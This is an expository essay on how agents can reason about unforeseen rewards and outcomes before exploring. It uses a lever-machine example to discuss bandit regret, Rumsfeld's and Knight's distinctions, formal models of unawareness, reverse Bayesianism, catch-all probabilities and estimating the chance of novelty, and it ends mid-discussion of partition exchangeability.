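# Unknown unknowns: reasoning about possible rewards before exploring

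## What an agent can fail to know about its rewards

An unknown unknown is a possibility that someone has not thought of. Any agent that has to act in an environment it has not explored can face this problem. In decision theory and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses actions and cares about the results, such as a person, an animal or a program. Its environment is whatever responds to its actions, and a reward is a number for how good an immediate result is for the agent. An agent new to an environment usually doesn't know how likely each reward is. It may also not know how large rewards can get, which actions produce them, or what kinds of outcome exist. Most of the mathematics of learning deals with the unknown probabilities, and it is far from obvious how much of it applies to the other gaps.

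### Two levers

An agent faces a machine with two levers. It knows that the left lever gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal chances, an average of 0.5. It has pulled the right lever ten times and got 0.4 every time. Repeated choice among options, or arms, with unknown average rewards is called a bandit problem. A Markov decision process is a fuller model, in which actions also move the agent between states and the reward depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as "always pull left". Pulling the right lever again to learn about it is exploration, which probably reduces the agent's reward, since the left lever looks better by 0.1 a pull.

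Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with always acting on full knowledge of the environment. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) calculate it by subtracting the current policy's average reward from the best policy's in each round of learning, then adding up the differences. If the right lever always gives 0.4, the ten pulls add 1 to the agent's regret. But if it gives 0.4 nineteen times in twenty and 10 otherwise, its average reward is 0.88, and an agent that gives up on it and pulls left a hundred times adds 38 to its regret. Ten rewards of 0.4 in a row do little to rule this out, because such a lever produces them about 60% of the time if pulls are independent.

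The levers illustrate four different conditions an agent can be in. The agent knows the left lever's payoff in the sense that it knows every possible outcome and how often each occurs, though it can't predict the next pull.

The agent does not know the right lever's average payment. Suppose a plate on the machine truthfully says that every payment is between 0 and 1. The agent can then learn a good deal from its ten pulls. If the lever pays something other than 0.4 with probability p, its average is at most 0.4(1 − p) + p, which exceeds 0.5 only when p is more than 1/6. With p that high, the lever would pay 0.4 ten times in a row less than 17% of the time.

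Without the plate, the agent no longer knows the range of rewards, so the same ten pulls are much weaker evidence. A lever with a top prize of 10 beats the left one on average if it pays that prize a little more than once in a hundred pulls. At that rate, its first ten pulls would still all pay 0.4 about nine times in ten.

Finally, there may be a third lever behind a panel that the agent has never thought of. The agent has no estimate of this lever's reward because its model of the machine doesn't include the lever.

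An agent can know the range of its possible rewards without knowing all the actions it can take, or vice versa. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018) points out that, with a few exceptions, even methods built for changing rewards or noisy sensors require a complete list of states and actions before learning starts. Zhu and colleagues don't require a complete list of states, so their agent can arrive in a state it was unaware of. But they still assume a limit on reward. Their agent's upper bound on value starts at H, the number of steps in an episode, which is a true upper bound only if no step gives an average reward above 1.

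### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

The popular names for these gaps come from a press briefing by Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, on 12 February 2002. According to CNN's transcript, *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), a reporter mentioned reports of no direct link between Iraq and terrorists, and asked whether there was evidence that Iraq had tried, or was willing, to supply them with weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld replied that there are known knowns, which we know we know, known unknowns, which we know we do not know, and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know", which he thought tend to be the difficult ones.

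Rumsfeld later defined both terms in his memoir, *Known and Unknown*. Known unknowns are gaps in our knowledge that we know exist, such as the exact extent of Iran's nuclear weapons program. Unknown unknowns are gaps that we do not know exist, and his example is the attack of 11 September 2001. He had first heard a version of the phrase in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA, but Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, trace it to engineering circles in the 1950s.

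Someone at the briefing asked whether Iraq's dealings with terrorists were an unknown unknown, and Rumsfeld would not say. By the definitions he later gave, they could not have been one for anyone in the room, because a reporter had just asked about them.

A person can know about a gap in their knowledge and still not have it in mind when it matters, so Faulkner and colleagues count something as a known unknown only if the person is aware of the gap at the relevant time. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson similarly count an agent as aware of a possibility if the agent could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. An engineer who built the machine years ago and has forgotten the lever behind the panel is therefore unaware of it for now, just like someone who never knew about it.

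The other problem is that Rumsfeld's wording, taken literally, covers ordinary mistakes. An agent wrongly convinced that the right-hand lever always gives a reward of 0.4 does not know that it lacks the correct answer. But it can still ask what the lever gives and reconsider its answer, which it cannot do for a lever it has never thought of. It seems better to reserve "unknown unknown" for possibilities the agent has not conceived of.

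In this usage, the term is always relative to an agent. *Black Swans and Financial Stability* (Barth and Schreft, 2025) repeats an observation by the writer Nassim Taleb that fits Rumsfeld's own example: the September 11 attacks were unexpected for many people, but not for those who planned them.

### Knight's risk and uncertainty

People often confuse this distinction with a similar, older one. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases in which one knows how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with a die, or from statistics, as with fires in buildings. A business can treat risk in this sense as a fixed cost, as a champagne maker does when a nearly constant share of bottles burst, an example Knight borrowed. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group, such as a manufacturer's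 decision to enlarge his factory. The manufacturer forms an estimate, and perhaps judges how good it is, but he has no comparable cases to check it against.

Knight distinguishes chances that one can measure from chances that one cannot, while Rumsfeld distinguishes gaps in knowledge that one is aware of from gaps that one is not. A known unknown can fall on either side of Knight's distinction. The next throw of a die is a known unknown, and it is pure risk because one can measure its chances. The price of copper twenty years from now, an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes that Faulkner and colleagues discuss, is also a known unknown, but Keynes held that there was no scientific basis for calculating any probability of it. Knight himself describes an urn of red and black balls in proportions that a bettor does not know. The bettor knows every possible colour but not the odds,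 so he would have to act as if the chances were even.

Barth and Schreft, who write about financial crises, place events on a single scale. Events with known odds are known knowns, events with unknown odds are known unknowns, and events missing from the list of possibilities are unknown unknowns. They note that Knight never states whether people facing uncertainty know what the possible events are, although he implies that they do. The scale suits their aim of turning regulators' attention from prediction to resilience, but it oddly makes the next throw of a die a known known, even though nobody knows how the die will land.

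Knight gave one sentence to the events missing from everyone's list. "For completeness", he wrote, one should perhaps add a further factor, occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment. His main argument does not cover such events. Knight held that when a single decision is at stake, whether an uncertainty is measurable does not affect how a person acts, because he expresses his opinion as a probability and acts on it as on any other. An agent can do this for the right lever but not for the lever behind the panel, because it has no opinion about that lever.

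### What kind of question the highest reward is

Any agent that understands rewards at all can ask what the highest reward in its environment is. The upper limit of the reward range is therefore a known unknown, however little the agent knows about it. This conclusion seems too easy, because the limit may depend on outcomes the agent cannot conceive of.

For any gap in a person's knowledge, Faulkner and colleagues divide the candidate answers into three groups: those she has imagined and thinks possible, those she has imagined and ruled out, and those she has never imagined. Their example is a gambler who knows only the European roulette wheel, with pockets numbered 0 to 36, and sits down at an American one, which also has a 00. She can ask where the ball will land, so the result is a known unknown for her, but she has never imagined that it could be 00.

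Questions whose answer is a single number are a special case. The gambler has never thought of 00, but anyone who can count can think of a higher price for copper. If the price ends up outside the range someone allowed, Faulkner and colleagues argue, that person most likely considered such prices and dismissed them. Similarly, an agent that takes 1 to be the most the machine can pay can still understand the number 50. It may just lack a reason to take 50 seriously, and that reason may be behind the panel.

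Faulkner and colleagues use the term "influences" for features of the world that affect which of the imagined answers turns out to be true. For example, whether a European war will break out has only two possible answers, both obvious, but nobody may have thought of the influences that will decide between them. An agent that knows it is missing an influence can at least be cautious, but it cannot take into account one that has never occurred to it.

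The upper limit is a known unknown, but the outcomes and actions that determine it may be unknown unknowns. An agent can always assign a probability to every possible value of the upper limit. The result will look complete because it covers every number, even if the agent's picture of the environment is missing large pieces.

Steele and Stefánsson give a case, loosely based on Australia in the 1920s, in which the missing pieces are easy to see afterwards. A conservationist who cares only about eradicating weeds and pests can release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus, the prickly pear, or keep paying people to uproot it by hand. The worst result on her list is a thriving cactus and wasted resources. She has not considered that the moth might attack native plants and become a pest itself, so the true worst case lies below the bottom of her range. She has also overlooked other things she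 could do, such as a targeted chemical treatment. In her case an outcome is missing and so is a lever. (The real moth did its job. Some other animals brought to Australia to control pests did not turn out so well.)

### Agents that suspect a gap

Two agents can be unaware of the same lever but differ in whether they suspect they are missing something. One believes that the two levers it sees are the whole machine. The other has met machines with panels before and believes there is probably something it has not thought of, though it cannot say what. Steele and Stefánsson argue that this second belief is coherent, because agents learn to recognise situations in which their awareness is likely to grow, even though they cannot predict what they will become aware of. One of their examples is solar radiation management, a technique that could reduce climate change. Even its proponents admit that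 science cannot yet predict all its global effects. Formal models of awareness differ in how they represent such a suspicion, but only an agent that has it can see a reason to look behind the panel.

An agent can also suspect from its rewards that it is missing something. The agent in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) assumes that its reward depends on a set of variables, some of which it may not know about. After each trial, it tries to fit a reward function to everything it has seen. If two trials match on every variable it knows about but give different rewards, no function of those variables fits, and the agent asks which variable it is missing. The answers it receives guarantee that it eventually learns the true reward function.

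This test works only if rewards don't depend on chance. If the right lever suddenly gives a reward of 3, an agent that expects a fixed reward has to conclude that its understanding is incomplete, while an agent that allows for chance can attribute it to luck. The test also needs a surprising reward, which a lever that nobody has pulled can't provide.

An agent can also suspect that it is unaware of something without knowing what that might be. Zhu and colleagues assume a "homeland condition": with high probability, states the agent is unaware of are no more valuable than the average of those it knows. Applied loosely to the levers, this condition implies that the hidden lever would average no more than about 0.45, which is worse than the left lever, so a sensible agent would leave the panel shut. The assumption is reasonable in their example of a spacecraft leaving its home planet, but using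 it as a general rule would decide in advance much of what the agent would explore to find out.

### What depends on the upper limit

Before exploring anything, an agent has to start deciding how long to search, what to settle for and how much a trial is worth. Each decision depends on the upper limit of the possible rewards.

Suppose an agent will abandon the right lever only after a run of 0.4s so long that any lever better than the left one would have less than a 5% chance of producing it. If no payment can exceed 1, the agent needs 17 pulls. With a limit of 10 it needs 287, and with a limit of 1,000 it needs about 30,000. The number of pulls grows roughly in proportion to the limit, so no run of 0.4s is long enough for an agent that can't put an upper limit on the payments.

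The largest possible reward matters just as much when the agent decides what to settle for. If a machine never gives more than 1, a lever that gives 0.95 every time is nearly the best possible, and the agent can reasonably stop there. The same lever might be a poor choice on a machine that can give 100.

Suppose an agent has 100 pulls left and the best lever it knows pays 0.5 on average. It uses one pull to try a new lever. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the agent loses at most 0.5 on average by trying the lever, and can gain at most 0.5 on each of the remaining 99 pulls, or 49.5 in total. Raising the upper limit to 10 increases the possible gain to 940.5 but doesn't change the possible loss. With no upper limit, the possible loss is still at most 0.5 but the possible gain is unbounded, so the agent can't work out the value of the trial without assuming something about rewards it has never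 seen.

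## Representing and revising the set of possibilities

An agent can estimate the value of pulling a lever by multiplying each possible reward by its probability and adding the results, but it must first list the possible outcomes. Suppose an agent believes that an untried lever gives a reward of 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, for an expected reward of 0.4. The lever also occasionally drops a token that opens a drawer containing a prize worth 10. The agent has never thought of tokens, so its estimate leaves out this prize.

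The probabilities of everything on the list have to add up to 1, and 0.6 and 0.4 already do, so there is none left for the token. Ordinary learning can't change this. When an agent learns that E is true, the standard rule, conditionalisation, sets its new probability for any A to P(A and E)/P(E). The agent rules out whatever conflicts with E and scales up the probabilities of the rest. If it learns that the lever won't pay 0, the probability of a 1 rises from 0.4 to 1. Karni and Vierø (2010) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism* that under this rule an agent's set of possibilities can only shrink, whereas real discoveries often enlarge it. Columbus, for example, could weigh the chances of drowning, turning back or reaching India, but not of finding a new continent.

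An agent that is unaware of the token has no probability for it or for its absence. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) distinguishes this from giving an event A zero probability, which means the agent has ruled it out. Conditionalising on evidence E helps in neither case, because the unaware agent has no P(A) to update, and P(A and E) is zero whenever P(A) is zero.

### Why one set of states is not enough

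Economists usually describe uncertainty with a state space, the set of all the complete ways the world might be. Exactly one of these states is the actual one. An event is a set of states, such as all the states in which a token drops, and in the most common version an agent knows an event if it holds in every state the agent considers possible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, asked whether an agent in such a model can be unaware of anything. They required three things of unawareness:

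- Plausibility: an agent that is unaware of an event does not know that the event is true, and does not know that it doesn't know this.
- KU introspection: an agent never knows that it is unaware of one particular event.
- AU introspection: an agent that is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

KU introspection still allows an agent to suspect that it has missed some possibility. Dekel and colleagues use "unaware" only for possibilities that the agent has not foreseen, such as AIDS for a doctor fifty years before they wrote.

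The three conditions look harmless, but together they imply that an agent that is unaware of something also fails to know something that is true in every state. Suppose the agent is unaware of tokens. By AU introspection, it is unaware that it is unaware of tokens. By plausibility, it then does not know that it does not know that it is unaware of tokens. But KU introspection makes "the agent does not know that it is unaware of tokens" true in every state, so the agent fails to know a statement that is always true. In symbols, with U for unawareness, K for knowledge, ¬ for "not" and S for the set of all states, U(E) ⊆ UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E) = ¬K(S).

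Standard models assume necessitation, which means that agents know whatever is true in every state. This makes ¬K(S) empty, so an agent can't be unaware of tokens or of anything else. Replacing necessitation with monotonicity, the assumption that an agent knows whatever follows from an event it knows, doesn't solve the problem. Every event implies S, so an agent that knew any event would know S. An agent that had never thought of tokens wouldn't know S, so it would know nothing, not even that the machine has a left lever.

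A modeller could give up both assumptions, and Dekel and colleagues constructed an example in which this works. They then ruled it out with a much weaker requirement, that an agent aware of a statement knows trivial truths about it, such as that the statement implies itself. Together with the three conditions, this requirement implies that an agent unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

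The weaker requirement has such serious consequences because a standard state space identifies a statement with the set of states in which it is true. "If a token drops, a token drops" and "if the lever pays 1, it pays 1" are both true in every state, so an agent can't know one without knowing the other.

Dekel and colleagues illustrate the same point with a story about Sherlock Holmes. A dog would have barked at a human intruder, and a cat would have howled at a dog. Neither made a sound, so Holmes concludes that nobody came, while Watson concludes nothing. There are three states (a human intruder, a dog, nobody), and Watson seems to be unaware of the human intruder only in the state where nobody came. "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" and "nobody came" are therefore the same set of states. Watson is aware of the possibility that nobody came, so in the model he is also aware of the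 possibility that he is unaware of a human intruder, which requires him to be aware of a human intruder.

Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to treating each state as both the modeller's and the agent's description of a way the world might be. An agent that has never thought of tokens should be considering states in which "a token drops" is neither true nor false, but a standard state space has no such states. They sketch a model that adds them, which removes the contradiction.

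In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) developed a general model of this kind for several agents. It contains many state spaces, some with a richer vocabulary than others, and an agent reasons within a space no richer than its awareness allows. Another way to avoid the result comes from the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern. The modeller keeps a full language and gives each agent an awareness set, the part of the language that the agent understands. Piermont uses a version in which an agent assigns probabilities only to statements in its awareness set.

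Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues against abandoning the standard model. He claims that any agent that is unaware of something violates necessitation, so nobody can use necessitation to refute the model, and he proposes a revised version that allows for unawareness. The theorem about trivial truths limits this approach, because anyone who keeps the standard space and the three conditions has to accept agents that are aware of a statement yet don't know that it implies itself. It seems simpler to keep two lists, one for what can happen and one for what the agent has thought of.

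### Two ways for awareness to grow

Steele and Stefánsson describe the agent's own list of possibilities in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. They start from basic propositions, which are statements without "and", "or" or "not". The basic propositions that an agent is aware of make up its awareness context. A possibility marks each of these propositions true or false, in a combination that the agent thinks could occur.

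Their example is a filmgoer who wonders what the local cinema is showing. She has thought of two languages, French and German, and two genres, thriller and comedy. Whether the film is French, German, a thriller, or a comedy gives four statements, which can be true or false in sixteen combinations. She assumes that a film has exactly one language and one genre, so only four possibilities remain. She then realizes that the film could also be a drama, which adds French and German dramas and brings the total to six. This is awareness growth by expansion, in which an agent discovers possibilities missing from a list it had thought was complete.

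Alternatively, she may realise that the film's language could be easy or difficult, which matters because her French and German are poor. This growth by refinement splits each of the four old possibilities in two, making eight. Refinement can also be partial, for instance if only French films differ in difficulty.

Discovering tokens at the machine is an expansion, because the agent's next pull now has three possible results instead of two. Suppose the agent instead notices a dial on the side of the machine that points to either red or blue. This is a refinement, because the agent still expects a 0 or a 1, but each can now come with the dial on red or on blue. The range of rewards is unchanged, although the dial may affect the odds.

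In Karni and Vierø's framework, discovering a new action refines the existing states, because each state lists what every available action would produce. For example, two levers that can each yield 0 or 1 give four states. If the agent discovers a third outcome, there are nine states, five of them new. If it discovers a third lever instead, there are eight, because each old state splits into one in which the new lever would yield 0 and one in which it would yield 1. Finding the lever behind the panel is therefore a refinement, and it leaves the agent's highest conceivable reward unchanged unless the new lever can also produce an outcome that no other lever can.

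### Keeping the old odds

Once the agent knows about tokens, it needs new probabilities. Karni and Vierø propose a rule they call reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratio P(E)/P(F) the same after the discovery for any two old possibilities E and F that had nonzero probability. If the agent chooses to give the token a probability of 0.2, it splits the remaining 0.8 between the old outcomes in their old proportion of 3 to 2, so the probability of a payment of 0 falls from 0.6 to 0.48 and that of a payment of 1 falls from 0.4 to 0.32. Adding an outcome therefore shrinks the old probabilities by a common factor, whereas in ordinary Bayesian learning, ruling out an outcome increases the remaining probabilities by a common factor.

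Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choices. For example, one bet might give the agent 2 if the lever pays 0, and another might give it 3 if the lever pays 1. Neither bet gives anything if a token drops. At the original probabilities each bet is worth 1.2, so the agent is indifferent between them. Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery does not change the agent's preference between two bets that differ only on old possibilities, so the agent must still be indifferent after the discovery. The revised probabilities meet this requirement because they make both bets worth 0.96. If the ratio between the probabilities of the old outcomes had changed, the agent would prefer one of the bets. The derivation also assumes that the discovery does not change the agent's attitude to risk.

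For a refinement, the rule applies to the old possibilities as wholes. The agent that notices the dial can divide its 0.6 between red and blue however it likes, as long as the parts add up to 0.6.

Karni and Vierø also apply the rule to outcomes that an agent has thought of but considers impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the bowls bred the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but saw no link. An agent that is certain no payment exceeds 1, and then sees a payment of 50, is in a similar position. Conditionalisation can't raise a probability from zero, but the agent can give large payments some probability and scale down its other probabilities in proportion.

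The rule does not determine how much probability the new outcome gets, and most of the lever's value can depend on that probability. If the token gets 0.2, the lever is worth 0.32 + 2 = 2.32 a pull. If the token gets 0.01, the lever is worth 0.496, slightly less than a lever that averages 0.5. The agent follows reverse Bayesianism in both cases but pulls different levers. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this gap but deny that it is a special weakness, since ordinary Bayesianism does not determine an agent's initial probabilities either. The parallel is fair, but it is little help to an agent that has just seen its first token and must choose a lever.

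### When a discovery changes the old odds

The rule can't cover every pair of statements that exclude each other. The probability of "The lever does not pay 0" rose from 0.4 to 0.52 because the statement now includes the token. If the agent had to preserve the ratio between this statement and its opposite, it could never give the token any probability. Steele and Stefánsson therefore state the rule only for basic propositions.

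The philosopher Anna Mahtani also rejects reverse Bayesianism as a general requirement. As de Canson reports in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, she argues that whether it holds is sensitive to how one represents the growth. A variation on the lever example shows how. Suppose the agent calls a payment of 1 "a win", because it is the only win it knows. The agent gives both descriptions a probability of 0.4, and a payment of 0 a probability of 0.6. Then it learns about tokens, which are also wins. It can't keep the odds of both "a payment of 1" and "a win" at 2 to 3 against a payment of 0, because a win is now more likely than a payment of 1. The rule gives a consistent answer only once one of the two descriptions is treated as basic. Steele and Stefánsson accept that their version depends on the agent's language in this way, and they regard this dependence as a real feature of awareness.

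Their main objection is that a discovery can be evidence about the old possibilities, in which case the ratio should change. Nineteenth-century physicists had views about whether a moving observer would measure a different speed of light, but they had never considered the special theory of relativity. After Einstein introduced it and they came to accept it, their relative confidence in those views changed, and nobody thinks they were irrational.

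Considering a new idea can change someone's beliefs even if they don't accept it. For example, someone sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening when the partner was supposed to be working late, and becomes convinced that the two are having an affair and aren't just warm friends. Another friend suggests that they might be planning a surprise birthday party. The suspicious person hadn't thought of this, and merely considering it makes an affair seem less likely compared with a warm friendship.

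Both of these are expansions, but refinement can also change how likely existing possibilities are relative to each other. When the filmgoer realises that a film's language can be easy or difficult, she remembers that the cinema's owner is rather simple-minded and decides that the language is probably easy. She associates easy language with thrillers, so a thriller becomes more likely compared with a comedy. One might object that she should already have expected a simple film and is only correcting sloppy reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she had not considered language as a way for a film to be simple, and could not have made the inference without that link.

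The same thing can easily happen with rewards. An agent that discovers that a machine can also pay out a token worth 10 may infer that the machine pays 0 more often than it had thought, to offset the cost of the token. If the agent moves to probabilities of 0.7 for a payment of 0, 0.2 for a payment of 1 and 0.1 for the token, the ratio between the probabilities of the two old outcomes rises from 1.5 to 3.5. This revision seems sensible, but reverse Bayesianism forbids changing that ratio.

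A defender could fall back on a weaker principle, which Steele and Stefánsson call Awareness Rigidity. It says that the agent's new probabilities, given that one of the possibilities it used to recognise is true, should equal its old ones. The original example satisfies this principle, since 0.48/0.8 is 0.6. But a refinement adds nothing outside the old possibilities, so the principle would require every old probability to stay the same, and the filmgoer violates it too. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether an agent can rationally violate it in an expansion.

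Another defence separates the discovery from the evidence that comes with it. On this view, the agent first makes room for the new possibility without changing the ratios between the old probabilities, and then learns from the evidence in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson found this artificial, because the supposed second step would be a change of mind with nothing to prompt it.

Piermont turned the two steps into a rule called extended Bayesianism. In his main example, the revision does have a prompt, a call from a doctor. A patient has one of three diseases, A with probability 1/2, and B and C with probability 1/4 each. His doctor tells him that C comes in two variants and that the tests rule out one of them. The patient had never heard of the variants, so he had no probability for what he has just learned. He can still divide the 1/4 for C between them, say 1/8 each, then remove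 the excluded variant and scale up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. This gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. A is still twice as likely as B, as reverse Bayesianism requires, but is now four times as likely as C, up from twice.

This handles discoveries that arrive together with news. It helps less with the filmgoer, because Piermont's rule reduces to reverse Bayesianism when the agent, like the filmgoer, has ruled nothing out. But Piermont allows that the existence of a concept can itself be evidence. A card player who thinks his opponent is playing irrationally may learn that the game has two variants, and then suspect that she is playing sensibly by the rules of the other variant. Piermont adds that anyone who becomes aware of something also learns that they used to be unaware of it. One could count facts like these as the filmgoer's evidence.

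But the rule then constrains the agent very little. Facts of this kind could be true or false under each of the old possibilities, and Piermont shows that learning such a fact can change the probabilities of those possibilities almost arbitrarily. Suppose the agent notices the dial and sees that it points to blue. If the agent assigns to blue 0.06 of the 0.6 probability it had given a payment of 0, and 0.36 of the 0.4 it had given a payment of 1, the probability of a payment of 1 rises from 0.4 to about 0.86. A different division could have lowered it. The only firm restriction is that anything with a probability of zero stays at zero. Piermont compares such discoveries to paradigm shifts and thinks that a rule for updating beliefs should leave this freedom.

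Steele and Stefánsson conclude that reverse Bayesianism suits discoveries that are irrelevant to the two possibilities being compared. This seems right, but an agent using the rule still has to judge relevance for itself. It should keep the probability ratio fixed by default, and change it when it can say why the discovery favours one old possibility over the other.

### How people respond to unforeseen events

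In *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people keep the old probability ratios, as reverse Bayesianism requires, by exposing participants to events they had not foreseen. When the changed world kept elements of the old one, participants did not systematically depart from reverse Bayesianism. When a complete change of regime was possible, they eventually gave up their model of the old world and adopted an entirely different one.

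This fits the theoretical dispute rather well. Someone who discovers that a familiar machine also drops tokens has little reason to rethink how often it pays 0 and 1, whereas someone who suspects that the machine has been swapped has strong reason to do so. The finding does not show that each participant calculated ratios, since individual errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

Becker and colleagues' earlier paper, also called *Reverse Bayesianism*, reports two preregistered experiments in which participants did not seem to expect an unknown event when it was reasonably unforeseeable. People may therefore handle a new possibility quite sensibly without having allowed for it beforehand.

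### Making room in advance

An agent could reserve some probability for unforeseen outcomes from the start. It could give 0.48 to a payment of 0, 0.32 to a payment of 1 and 0.2 to a catch-all, "something else". When it discovers tokens, it splits the catch-all, perhaps into 0.15 for a token and 0.05 for something else. The other probabilities don't have to change, and the agent has divided an existing possibility instead of adding a new one.

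De Canson argues that awareness always grows this way, through the agent becoming better able to tell possibilities apart. She defends what she calls orthodox Bayesianism, on which an agent's probabilities obey the usual laws, the agent learns by conditionalisation, and the full set of possibilities covers everything that is possible, not just what the agent has in mind. A new idea doesn't change what is possible, so the full set can't expand. In her example, a person with a wrapped book has thought of novels and poetry but has never heard of short stories. "Neither a novel nor poetry" is already among this person's possibilities, and discovering short stories divides it into "short stories" and "something else still".

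De Canson points out that the probability laws require a Bayesian to include the catch-all. An agent that has a probability for rain also has one for no rain, and an agent that has a probability for "a novel or poetry" also has one for "neither". Most of her opponents assume instead that a Bayesian adds the catch-all as a precaution, so that there will be something to divide later.

Steele and Stefánsson prefer their awareness contexts because they doubt that a catch-all makes sense from the agent's point of view. To understand "everything I have not thought of", the agent seems to need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, which it lacks. They accept that an agent can believe something as unspecific as "none of the above", but they deny that rationality obviously requires every agent to.

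In a later reply, *On Algebra Relativisation*, de Canson shows a problem that awareness contexts can cause. If the agent's possibilities are only the ones it can name, their probabilities add up to 1, and the agent should bet its life that one of them is true. The filmgoer would have to stake everything on the film being a thriller or a comedy, simply because she can't name another genre. But she can fail to think of another genre without believing that none exists. At the machine, the agent would have to accept a bet at any stake that it will never get more than the best outcome on its list.

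As de Canson notes, Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* also gives a catch-all to agents that suspect they have left something out. She goes further and would give one to every agent that does not positively believe its list is complete, even if it has never considered the question. Her version seems better for deciding what to bet, because an agent that has merely not wondered about the panel has no grounds for certainty about what is behind it. An awareness context may still better describe how such an agent actually reasons.

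The older and more common complaint is that there is no principled way to choose the catch-all's probability. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote of its "utter intractability", and several later writers agree. A physicist can compare two theories by how well they fit the data, but can't check the fit of a theory that hasn't been formulated.

De Canson answers that an agent can know a good deal about an outcome without being able to describe it. If the book comes from a friend who loves experimental literature, it may well be neither a novel nor poetry. A physicist who knows how many successful theories have collapsed can reasonably expect the current ones to collapse too. She adds that ordinary possibilities are often just as hard to assess. The person with the book may have no idea whether a novel is more likely than poetry, but no one proposes to drop novels from the model for that reason.

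This refutes the claim that a catch-all can never have a well-founded probability. But both of her favourable examples depend on a track record or on knowledge of the source. An agent that has met many machines and been surprised by some of them can use numerical rules to turn that record into a probability of novelty. An agent at its first machine has no record, and orthodox Bayesianism gives it no reason to choose 0.2 over 0.001. De Canson can fairly say that this is ordinary ignorance about initial probabilities and not a special defect of catch-alls, but the agent still has to choose a probability.

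Salmon stressed a further difficulty: to update the catch-all on data, the agent needs to know how likely its observations would be if the truth were something it has not thought of. Suppose that before the lever paid 0.4 ten times in a row, the agent had given probability 0.9 to the hypothesis that it pays 0.4 nineteen times in twenty and 10 otherwise, and 0.1 to the catch-all. The ten payments had a probability of about 0.6 under the stated hypothesis, but could have had any probability from 0 to 1 under the catch-all. The catch-all's new probability could therefore be anything from 0 to about 0.16.

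De Canson mentions imprecise probabilities as an option worth exploring. They represent an agent's opinion by a set of probability functions instead of one. The range from 0 to 0.16 is an opinion of this kind, and it is narrow enough to be useful. It depends on the initial 0.1, but a probability can't go above 1 however badly the agent chooses that number. The agent also needs a figure for the reward that goes with "something else" before it can say what a pull is worth, and that reward has no upper limit.

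## Estimating the chance of meeting something new

An agent's best guide to the probability of meeting something new is how often it has done so before. Suppose ten pulls of a lever have produced four different outcomes, three of them only once. The agent has little reason to assume that the next pull will give one of those four. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Zabell, 1992) treats this as an instance of the sampling of species problem. For example, an observer in new terrain expects to see crows but comes across a giant panda. Even if the observer could not have foreseen the panda, they can use the number of species seen so far to judge how likely they are to see another new one.

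### Past surprises as evidence

Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, consider how people can come to think they are missing something. In their model of games, a player who is unaware of some moves reasons within a smaller game that leaves those moves out. She is aware of everything in the smaller game, so she can never deduce that she is unaware of anything. But she can remember earlier discoveries, each of which showed her that she had been unaware of something.

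Grant and Quiggin turn this into a test. Experience supports a statement if the player believes it was once true and does not believe it was ever false. The statement "There is something I am unaware of" passes after a single discovery. It can't fail later, because the player can never establish that she was once aware of everything.

Noticing that other people have overlooked something is evidence that we may have too. In an example that Grant and Quiggin adapt from Heifetz and colleagues, a buyer can offer a fixed price for a firm. The owner has thought of a lawsuit that would lower the firm's value, but not of a business opportunity that would raise it. The buyer has thought of the opportunity but not of the lawsuit. Each sees that the other has overlooked something, and each thinks that trading can only help. If the buyer assumes that she is no better than the owner at thinking of everything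 relevant, she should suspect that the owner knows of something bad, and not make the offer.

Grant and Quiggin admit that such reasoning could be paralysing if taken to an extreme, so they balance it with induction from past success. A player who has always thought of the relevant possibilities at least n moves before they arose can treat the last n moves of a game as a "small world" in which nothing important is missing. An agent about to make its last pull on a familiar machine could reasonably do the same.

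These arguments can easily conflict, and neither gives a numerical estimate. One discovery long ago passes the test just as well as nine in the last ten pulls, although the two records should lead to different expectations.

### Beliefs about repeats

Schipper (2022) argues in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* that an agent that has never thought of tokens can still have beliefs about whether the third pull will repeat the first. He numbers the pulls and groups those with the same outcome. Two pulls can be grouped in two ways, because their outcomes either match or differ. Three pulls can be grouped in five ways, and four in fifteen. Each grouping can be described without naming any outcome, so an agent can assign probabilities to all of them before its first pull.

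The agent must be able to tell whether two outcomes are of the same kind, which is not trivial when outcomes are amounts of reward. If a lever gives rewards of 0.41, 0.39, 0.40 and 0.42, an agent that counts every amount as a separate kind has met something new on every pull. If it rounds to one decimal place, all four rewards are of the same kind.

Schipper assumes that the agent's beliefs are partition exchangeable, which means that the probability of a grouping depends only on the sizes of its groups. For example, three pulls can produce two matching outcomes and one different one in three ways, depending on whether the different one comes first, second or third. The agent must consider all three equally likely. It can't yet tell the unseen outcomes apart, and it believes that every pull works in the same way, so it has no reason to prefer betting on one of these groupings over another.

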